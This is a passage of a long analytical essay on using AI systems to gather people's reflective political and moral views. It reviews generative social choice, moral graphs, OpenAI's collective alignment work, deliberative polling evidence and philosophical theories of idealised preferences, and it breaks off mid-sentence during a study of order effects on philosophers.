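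Large groups are harder to handle because a model can only read so many people's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can see no more than an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed can grow exponentially with the size of the group. But the proof relies on an odd case where almost any random handful of people has its own favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have some structure, for instance because they mostly vary along a few dimensions such as religious to secular, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

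In August 2024 the team tried the system on abortion policy, with GPT-4o in both roles. A sample of 100 US residents answered open questions about their views and where those views came from. They took a median of 26 minutes, compared with five for an opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments. The resulting slate had three clearly pro-choice statements, one clearly pro-life statement, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels.

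That figure needs a comparison, since almost any five varied statements would score fairly well after such a favourable matching. The team also gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five statements, and this slate scored 78 out of 100. So the elaborate procedure helped a little, but most of the satisfaction seems to come from offering people five positions instead of one. The team then looked for violations of the guarantee by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the team's slate and nine for the comparison slate, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. This test can't rule out a violation involving a statement on neither slate.

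The real models were imperfect, and the preference model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. *The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), the sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as such errors grow, so a group must be somewhat larger, and its members more dissatisfied, before the guarantee applies. The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a group's share of the participants determines its share of the words. If nine people in ten hold one view, that side gets nine tenths of the space, whereas giving each side one sentence would mislead readers about how common the views are. On drug reviews and a Polis consultation about improving a city, the paper's system did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

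A slate like this describes a disagreement well, and an official could trust it more than a consensus that hides one. But Parliament can't pass five laws on the voting age at once, so someone still has to choose or bargain, and the slate doesn't show which position people would move to if they kept talking.

### Which value is wiser?

The next design is meant to record that kind of movement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people improve their values as they meet new situations. Averaging values, or looking for values that bridge groups, would in their view discard this moral learning and miss the people who have learned the most. They also criticize the principles in Collective Constitutional AI as vague, citing an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

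This seems to conflict with the finding that ambiguous statements don't bridge, but both may be right. The Polis finding is about how statements compared with one another within particular debates. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI mostly agreed with one another from the start, and when people already agree, a pleasant generality can easily rank at the top.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. If you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately might be a value, but needing it to be open is not. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about their values, using a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might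 put to an AI system. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons carried in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The chatbot asked what the participant would attend to when responding. If she answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when she had lived by it. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of the things she attends to, and she could edit it. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

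The cards become points in a network that the researchers call a moral graph. Arrows record judgments that one value is wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Value A is wiser than value B for a person if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B in that context, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with other things that matter. The researchers collected these judgments by having GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers drew an arrow where a majority said yes. In one part of the graph, participants judged it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints.

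The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers picked the winners using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value with strong support. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgments raise D's score.

In the survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% said they had learned something about others' values. The researchers then showed people their own value with two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. This result is notable because most people don't enjoy hearing that someone else's value was judged wiser than theirs.

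The researchers also report a sign that the graph ranks values drawn from relevant experience more highly. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank results as more judgments came in, while it fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is one value in one scenario, and nobody has shown that such values usually rise in this way.

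The definition of "wiser" comes close to capturing what a person would think on reflection. It concerns a change that someone would look back on as learning, and it compares two particular values instead of relying on an ideal judge's verdict. The procedure falls well short of this definition, which requires someone to learn to choose by A and then find that she no longer needs B. In sessions with a median length of 15 minutes, participants instead read a short story about somebody else, which a language model had written to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

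Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias in the model. They note that the graph was coherent, with only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started. But GPT-4 also selected which changes were plausible enough to write up. If its outputs reflect a fairly consistent outlook, and participants tend to go along with a well-told story, the graph would be just as coherent. A better test would be to have GPT-4 write each story in both directions and to show each version to half the participants. If most people thought the character wiser whichever way she moved, the arrows would reflect the storytelling.

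The interviews may also hide real disagreements. Klingefjord and colleagues think conflicts over values are often illusory, because a slogan such as "abortion is murder" obscures a more personal value that opponents could respect. That is sometimes true, but the person may mean exactly what she says, and a list of what she pays attention to when comforting a friend can't replace her claim that abortion is murder. Two people can agree completely on how to advise a frightened girl but still vote for opposite abortion laws.

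In 2024 the researchers had not yet trained a model on their graph. They were working on a model with a new, larger graph to see whether users would prefer talking to it.

### Rankings of real responses

All these designs leave a gap between the words people approve and what a system does afterwards. OpenAI narrowed this gap by asking people to judge possible responses. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

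The participants didn't read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the document, which leaves much open to interpretation, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading. Some of the agreement may be with the people whose preferences trained the model rather than with the document.

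Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Some proposals clarified the Model Spec's wording where people wanted what OpenAI had already intended. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers weighed risks that couldn't be seen in the rankings, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI also observes that participants judged responses in isolation, so someone could prefer a response containing erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the system.

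That is a fair reason to hesitate before acting on a ranking. It was also a reason to explain the risk to the participants and ask them again, which would have brought the exercise much closer to considered views. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them either, and says its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant. Whether a company should have the last word is a question of authority, but even an ideal decision-maker would have learned only what people preferred before they heard the main objection. OpenAI still lists collective alignment among its public feedback mechanisms in *our approach to the model spec*.

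### What happens to a small group's objection

Suppose 12 of 100 residents would let 16-year-olds vote in local elections only if the council pays for lessons on government, and they know the school budget has no money for these lessons. Each design would lose this objection at a different point.

On Polis, one of the 12 could submit their concern about the budget as a statement, and other people might well approve it. But if the 12 vote like the rest of their camp on everything else, they won't form a cluster, and they can't block a statement that ignores the budget. With a slate of five statements, it takes 20 people to claim one, so the 12 are too few. A slate of ten would protect them by lowering the threshold to ten, but everyone would have more to read. Under Boehmer and colleagues' limit on length, 12 people could claim 12 words of a 100-word slate, just about enough to mention the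 budget.

The moral graph would probably have no place for the objection, because a school's budget is an instrumental concern and the interview is meant to uncover the values behind such concerns. The graph might record that these residents care about preparing young people for responsibility, but their opponents would happily agree that this matters. In an exercise like OpenAI's, the objectors could raise the budget in their written explanations, but a researcher or a model would then have to notice it. None of the four designs has a step where someone looks up the budget and tells the other 88.

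## How much do views change when people reflect, and do the changes last?

If someone told the other 88 residents about the school budget, some would presumably change their minds. Researchers have measured how many people change their minds this way, and occasionally how long the changes last, mostly in deliberations run by humans. But people's choices can differ from what they say they want even before anyone gives them new information.

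### Clicks and stated preferences

Online platforms mostly infer what users want from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for users with those they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that attacked the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

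*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model to show how this can happen even if a company wants to serve its users well. Users in the model have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want, and the company sees only their engagement. Suppose a resident opens an app to check whether the school is closed, gets drawn into a quarrel about the voting age, and regrets it 40 minutes later. Better local news might also have kept her there for 40 minutes, and she would have been glad of it. In the model, changes to the content that increase engagement can make users happier or unhappier, depending on the kind of change. Some changes raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

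So behaviour can be poor evidence of what people would endorse. Asking them is better, but people can state a preference they haven't thought through. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, they found less anger and hostility but possibly more content that users already agreed with. Someone can sincerely prefer to read people she agrees with without ever having weighed the other side's case.

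### A weekend in Dallas and the year after

In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought a random sample of 523 registered US voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and rated each from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without deliberating.

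At the start, 26 of the proposals divided Republicans and Democrats, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some views shifted by as much as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's views hardly changed.

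Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the same people through the 2020 presidential campaign. They combined the ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were:

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
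| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

These averages understate how much individuals moved over the weekend, because conservatives tended to move left and liberals right. Ten months later, most of the average change had disappeared. Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy, though health care looks like an exception. The control group's views had also drifted by then, and when Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to "wash out".

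They argue that this does not matter for public consultation. The poll records what people think after they have engaged with the competing arguments and while the issues are fresh, and that judgment can serve as a recommendation. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources.

I would accept this if everyone who reverted had simply forgotten the arguments.

In that case, the weekend's judgment would be the better-informed one. But some participants may have heard a good counterargument since then, and others may have been swayed by the friendly mood during the weekend. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by repeating the same questions.

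Other effects lasted better. Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing, and knew more about who controlled Congress. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* describes a similar, older case in which people still remembered what they had learned three months after deliberating about the single currency.

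In October 2020, participants also differed in their voting intentions, favouring Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The raw gap probably overstates the effect, since participants started with somewhat more liberal policy views than the control group. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict votes from people's initial characteristics, including their opinions of both candidates. Participants with middling policy scores still leaned towards Biden more than predicted. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening" that made people more engaged. They did not ask the policy questions again that October, so it is unclear whether these voters had returned to their post-deliberation views or held their old views but planned to vote differently.

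### Information, private thought and discussion

The Dallas weekend combined reading, expert testimony, discussion and time to think, so its results can't show which of these changed people's minds. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tried to separate these effects in a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. They surveyed the 12 jurors at the start, after the information phase and at the end, and found that attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They credit much of this to "deliberation within", in which people imagine others' positions and argue the matter out in their heads.

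The study can't show that private reflection matters more than talking, although others sometimes interpret the finding that way. Jurors questioned witnesses and chatted with one another during the information phase, which lasted three times as long as the discussion. They also knew they would soon have to defend their views to one another.

In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) ran three juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 jurors in all. They surveyed jurors before and after a break of two or three weeks between the day of testimony and the day of deliberation. On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, the average fell from 2.64 to −0.47 on the day of testimony. After the break it was −0.49, although jurors had a handbook and written answers to their remaining questions. Deliberation then lowered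 it to −1.30. Time to think at home therefore barely moved the average, though individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The results also give a little evidence that changes last, because the shift from the first day had not faded when the jurors came back.

Information on its own seems to do much less. Fishkin and colleagues report that in deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar result from Ireland in 2011, where a control group with the same information packs changed less than the people who went on to deliberate. These findings fit with the juries' results if information works best when people can question its source and expect to give reasons for their conclusions. For example, a resident who receives a leaflet about the school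 budget has little reason to study it unless she will have to explain her vote to a 16-year-old on Saturday.

### When a group already agrees

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After discussion, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues, so the gap between the cities grew. This is group polarisation, in which discussion among like-minded people makes their existing views more extreme.

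Members also agreed more with one another afterwards. In such a group, an AI mediator designed to win approval would get high immediate endorsement for its statement from people who had never heard a serious objection to it.

Landemore and Mercier's *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* offers one explanation of group polarisation, based on the argumentative theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people reason mainly to produce arguments for their own side and to judge the arguments of others. When people disagree, each side finds the weak points in the other's case. When they already agree, they accumulate arguments for the same view and have little reason to test them.

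Several differences in design could explain the contrast between Colorado and Dallas. America in One Room drew a national random sample and mixed its small groups, whereas the Colorado groups were like-minded by design. The Dallas participants also had the moderators, balanced briefing materials and opposing experts that are usual in a deliberative poll. Moderation may matter on its own, since Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Strandberg and Berg in which facilitated discussion prevented polarisation.

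Confidential questionnaires, which Fishkin uses to limit pressure to conform, are probably not enough by themselves to prevent polarisation. In Colorado, even anonymous opinions became more extreme and less varied. The mix of people is the most likely explanation for the different results, since polarisation needs a shared starting point, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. Researchers would have to assign people at random to mixed or like-minded groups and keep the moderators and materials the same.

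### Seven minutes with a chatbot

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment on whether an AI system can help people reflect before they talk. It involved 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one policy: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition in public, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions at the start. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale, then spent seven minutes on the activity for their condition:

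- **AI-guided reflection.** Participants talked with a chatbot that ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions were to help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. They forbade it to take a side or try to make anyone less extreme.
- **Unassisted reflection.** Participants wrote down their thoughts on the same questions, alone.
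- **No reflection.** Participants watched an unrelated video.

Each person then joined two others from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion, with no AI system present. The researchers tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group, and succeeded in 303 of the 391 groups.

The main outcome was discussion quality, measured by an index that scores each message on qualities such as justification of claims, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find agreement. On average, the groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected unassisted. The 0.31 difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, so the effect is fairly small. Unassisted reflection brought no detectable improvement over the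 video. The chatbot mainly helped groups with members on both sides, while one-sided groups scored about the same in all conditions.

The same language model that ran the chatbot also produced these scores. If participants picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing or way of arguing, the model may have scored them higher because their writing resembled its own. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had people check a random sample of 108 messages, and they report good agreement. This is reassuring about the scores for individual messages, but the evidence would be more convincing if human raters who didn't know which condition each discussion came from had scored enough whole discussions to test the effect itself.

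The researchers also tracked people's positions on the policy:

| | AI-guided reflection | Unassisted reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved on the scale before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end of the study, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

More than one in six people changed their answer after watching a video unrelated to the policy. Some may have kept thinking about the policy, but much of this change is probably normal variation in how people answer the same question twice. Compared with the video, the chatbot raised the share of people who changed their answer by about 13 percentage points, and unassisted reflection raised it by about 6.

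By the end of the discussion, the total change was nearly the same in all three conditions. People who had watched the video changed their views more during the discussion than people who had talked with the chatbot (0.70 points versus 0.55), so the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. The direction of change also didn't differ between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, though a system built to persuade might well do so.

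Unassisted reflection left people with more extreme positions than the video did (d = 0.14), as the argumentative theory would predict for people reasoning alone. They also rated their own understanding of the policy lower. In earlier work by Fernbach and colleagues, which the paper cites, people who discovered how little they could explain became more moderate, so it is odd that doubt and extremity rose together here. The extremity result is weak evidence because it comes from an exploratory analysis with 18 comparisons, about one of which would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and the difference was no longer significant after the discussion.

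The chatbot's effect on how well people felt they understood the other side also faded. Before the discussion, people who had used it said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did. After ten minutes of talking, this advantage was no longer significant, perhaps because the others had caught up by meeting real opponents. The study took about half an hour and had no later survey, so it did not measure lasting endorsement.

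### How to test for lasting endorsement

Suppose the town wants to know whether residents will stand by their statement on votes at 16 in local elections. It would need to survey them again after a few weeks and after several months, with a control group to show how much opinion had changed anyway. The later surveys should repeat the original policy questions and ask about the statement, since someone can keep her view on the voting age but stop thinking that the statement expresses it. Before the last survey, the researchers could remind a random half of the residents of the main arguments on both sides. If only those residents return to their earlier judgment, forgetting probably caused the reversion. If neither half returns, forgetting is a much less likely explanation.

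A single group can't show whether other residents would have reached the same result. The Scottish juries heard evidence on the same question with the same two facilitators, but their final views differed widely. On the wind-power scale, the jury in Helensburgh, where a wind farm was under consideration, fell from 0.43 to −8.21, while the one in Aberfeldy, which already had a wind farm nearby, fell only from 4.28 to 2.28. Local circumstances or the particular people on each jury may explain the difference, and Thompson and colleagues could not assign jurors to towns at random. To test how much results vary between groups, a town could randomly divide one pool of volunteers into many groups and keep the groups from communicating until they finished.

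Some variation between these groups would be due to chance. If residents are evenly split on the voting age, a random group of five will have at least four people on the same side 37.5% of the time before anyone speaks. So the researchers would have to check whether the groups end up further apart than their starting opinions would predict. If they do, the result depends partly on how the conversation happened to go. The order in which people hear the arguments could also affect the result, so the researchers should vary it between groups.

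Agreement between groups would also mean little if the same slanted AI system ran them all. The test should randomly assign groups to different facilitators, including trained people and AI systems from different developers, and give every group the same briefing materials. If groups with one model repeatedly choose the local compromise while groups with human facilitators leave the age at 18, the results reflect the facilitators more than the residents' views.

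Finally, residents should learn how the statement was written. The researchers could tell a random half of the residents how the drafts were filtered. The other half should read an equally detailed account of how human mediators choose their wording, because any description of the work behind a statement might make people warier of it. The test would need about 300 people in each half to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in endorsement from 80% to 70%, and more if members of the same group tend to answer alike. The chatbot experiment's final sample was almost twice that total, so recruiting enough people should be feasible. Surveying the same people again months later would be harder, but America in One Room still had 491 of its 523 participants after ten months.

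## Is there one answer a person would reach on reflection?

A survey after ten months shows whether a resident still holds the view she reached in a deliberation, but not what view she would have reached if she had met different people there or had thought about the voting age for another ten years. Philosophers who give authority to reflection often assume that it leads each person to one particular view. If her view depends instead on which argument she heard first, there may be no single view she would reach on reflection, and therefore none for an AI mediator to express accurately.

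### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of moral reflection. A person starts with her considered judgments, some about particular cases and some about general principles, and looks for conflicts among them. When two conflict, she revises one and checks again. She is in reflective equilibrium when her judgments and principles fit together and are stable, and she can use them to decide what to do.

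Suppose a resident believes that everyone who pays tax should have a vote, and also that 12-year-olds should not. Someone points out that 12-year-olds pay tax when they buy sweets. She could drop the principle, restrict it to income tax, or decide that 12-year-olds should vote after all. Each option would make her views consistent, and Rawls's method doesn't determine which she should choose. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels did most to develop, she also has to fit her views to background theories, such as what psychologists know about how teenagers make decisions. That would probably eliminate some of her options, but it might leave more than one. It may also fail to change a preference she formed because she had few choices, like the preference of Elster's fox.

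### Ideal advisers

Rawls describes work that a real person can do, at least in part. Other philosophers define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, by what a better-informed version of her would want:

- For Richard Brandt (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person's good is what she would want after it.
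- For Peter Railton (1986), a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want, if she looked at her situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.
- For Michael Smith (1994), what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do in her actual circumstances if she were fully rational. This takes true beliefs and also a set of desires that hang together and that she can justify.

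Brandt asks what a fully informed person would want for herself, which can give odd results. A fully informed resident wouldn't want to read a leaflet about the voting age, since she would already know everything in it, but the actual resident might need to read it. Railton avoids this problem by having the informed self advise the uninformed one. Smith keeps the adviser but requires that she also have made her own desires coherent, which is close to the process Rawls describes. Smith also considers more than a person's own good, since people have reasons to do things that don't benefit them.

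These theories allow that people can be mistaken about what is good for them, but still tie their good to their own desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still love it. In both cases, the desire the person would have if better informed is a better guide, and it is still the person's own. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), explains why that link is attractive. If a person's good need not connect with anything that would move her, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it.

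### Whether one adviser could know every option

To compare two lives, an adviser needs what Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian forerunner of these theories, called a "perfect forecast" of each, emotional as well as intellectual. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Loeb and Sobel all argued that nobody could have one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the approach unworkable. He gives the example of an adviser who must experience every first kiss a person might have in order to compare them. After a few, she can no longer experience the next one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

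Velleman objects that requiring information to be vivid does not settle which desires count. A resident could learn about the school budget from a spreadsheet, a film about one pupil, or a month in a classroom. All three could be accurate and vivid and still leave her wanting different things. Rosati adds that taking in so much information would change the person. The better-informed version of her, who is supposed to advise her, might have a character she neither shares nor trusts, and then it is hard to see why the advice should bind her.

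One possible repair is to let the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But nobody knows how a person would react to suddenly remembering thousands of lives, and there is no reason to expect a wise reaction. Asking only for information relevant to the choice seems more promising. This might be manageable for the voting age, though somebody has to decide which information is relevant. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible available, but he did not claim to have answered his own earlier objection.

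L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the same difficulty for ordinary life. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. A person can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for her, and afterwards she judges it by preferences that parenthood gave her. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a more awkward case, in which someone knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Her preferences therefore give no stable standard of what is better for her. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out who they will become. This may well be a sensible way to decide about children, but it does not use the later self's approval as the test.

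This problem is less severe for many public questions. A resident who is unsure what it is like to have the vote at 16 can ask people who had it at that age elsewhere. The problem is worse for policies that would change the people who judge them. For example, adults who grew up under a ban on smartphones for children would judge the ban by tastes they formed under it.

### Why improve on actual desires?

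In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles these theorists to look past the desires people actually have. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a flat battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. Similarly, Enoch argues, if informed desires are better because they are more reliable, they must be tracking something independent of desire, and the theorist has abandoned her theory. If she goes back to actual desires, she has to accept that it is good for someone to drink a glass of petrol he has mistaken for gin. Enoch also regards it as ad hoc to idealise merely because doing so gives more plausible answers.

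Sobel replies that the facts an adviser needs to get right are facts about the options. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour the taster ought to prefer. Someone who wants an option because she has a false picture of it wants, in a sense, the option as she imagines it. Enoch allowed that theorists can justify idealising if they admit to revising our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many of them do admit this. In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returned to the fact that these theorists privilege some of our responses over others.

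Sobel's answer works well for the marriage and the pineapple. It also covers the resident who approved a draft about lessons in schools without knowing that the schools had no money for them, so it is a clear reason to give people facts before asking what they think. But suppose she has all the facts and still wants teenagers to have a say, while dreading what some parents will do with their children's votes. She can't work out how much weight each concern deserves just by understanding the options more accurately.

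### The choice of procedure

*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), examines this remaining gap. Carlsmith imagines a robot with a slot in its program that reads "maximise paperclips". Its designers could give it any amount of knowledge and check that the slot stayed the same. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that the ideal adviser was meant to turn into a coherent set of values. So nobody can pick the right procedure by checking that it preserves a person's values, because her values are supposed to be whatever the procedure produces.

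In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers such a conversion brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it insight. A definition of her ideal self has to specify whether that self reads the novel.

Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the procedure. Full information looks neutral, but it leaves inner conflicts unresolved, and theorists who add calmness, empathy or freedom from bias are adding their own values. They could use the procedure that the person herself favours, as coherent extrapolated volition does in part by appealing to the people we wish we were. But she may be torn about this too, and theorists would have no way to say that she had chosen badly. They could use the procedure that her ideal self would favour,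 but this is like asking a divided group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. Many procedures would pass that test anyway, since a thoroughly brainwashed person will approve of having been brainwashed. Carlsmith concludes that the choice among procedures is itself a value judgment. People can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but have to decide for themselves how far to trust each one.

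Alex Horne reaches a similar view after considering whether ideal selves could settle their differences by something like a vote, or act as trustees for the actual person. He argues that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority. That seems like too much freedom, because a resident who always picks the adviser who already agrees with her is no longer taking advice.

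A natural reply to Carlsmith is that the procedures might converge, so that any sensible way of informing and questioning a person would lead her to much the same answer. He accepts that this is possible, and that some vagueness would do no harm. Whether the procedures converge is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes from much shorter periods of reflection than the theorists have in mind.

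Economists have had a similar argument. Behavioural economists who want to steer people towards better choices often assume that people have true preferences beneath their errors. Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The economist asks which she would choose if she made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside a fallible human being, and that there are no psychological grounds for believing in one. Even without lapses of attention or self-control, the diner may still want cake because she sees it, which is not an error of reasoning.

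Their criticism doesn't apply to every mistake. The man with the petrol wanted gin, and the user who regrets 40 minutes of quarrelling on an app can usually say why she opened it. In these cases, a correction can serve a settled aim. But when the setting creates the preference, there may be no underlying aim to recover.

### A case where order decides the verdict

A small model shows how this can happen to someone who listens fairly to both sides. Let 0 stand for a firm view that the voting age should stay at 18, and 1 for a firm view that it should be 16. A resident starts at 0.5 and votes for the change if she ends above 0.5. Each argument moves her halfway towards its side, so an argument for the change takes her from x to (x + 1)/2 and an argument against it takes her from x to x/2.

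| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, then con | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Keep 18 |
| Con, then pro | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Lower to 16 |

She hears the same two arguments in either order but votes differently, because the later argument halves the effect of the earlier one. Repeating the arguments doesn't fix this. If she keeps alternating between them, her view eventually swings between one third after each con argument and two thirds after each pro argument. Her starting point stops mattering, but her verdict now depends on which argument she hears last.

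The order of the arguments matters here because of the way she updates, and under another rule it would not. Suppose that each pro argument triples the odds she gives to the change and each con argument divides them by three. If she starts at even odds, a pro argument takes her to three to one, a probability of 0.75 as before, and the con argument brings her back to 0.5. The opposite order also ends at 0.5. Probability theory treats independent pieces of evidence this way, and a person who weighed arguments like this would reach the same view in whatever order she heard them.

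The order of arguments could still affect the ideal adviser. In the model, both orders contain the same arguments, but in life the first argument can affect which ones a person meets next. A resident who finds a 16-year-old taxpayer persuasive may join a campaign and spend a year among people who never mention pressure from parents. Carlsmith notes how much of anyone's outlook comes about this way, through a friend who recommends a book or a move to a new city. A theorist can stipulate that the ideal adviser eventually reads everything, but her view of the last book may still depend on which one she read first.

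### Order effects among professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that the order in which moral cases were presented shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though people who think about such cases for a living ought to be the hardest to sway. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

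Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. The other case was either Push, in which he pushes a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which he drops a person into its path by pulling a lever. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. The order also changed how many people gave their two cases the same rating:

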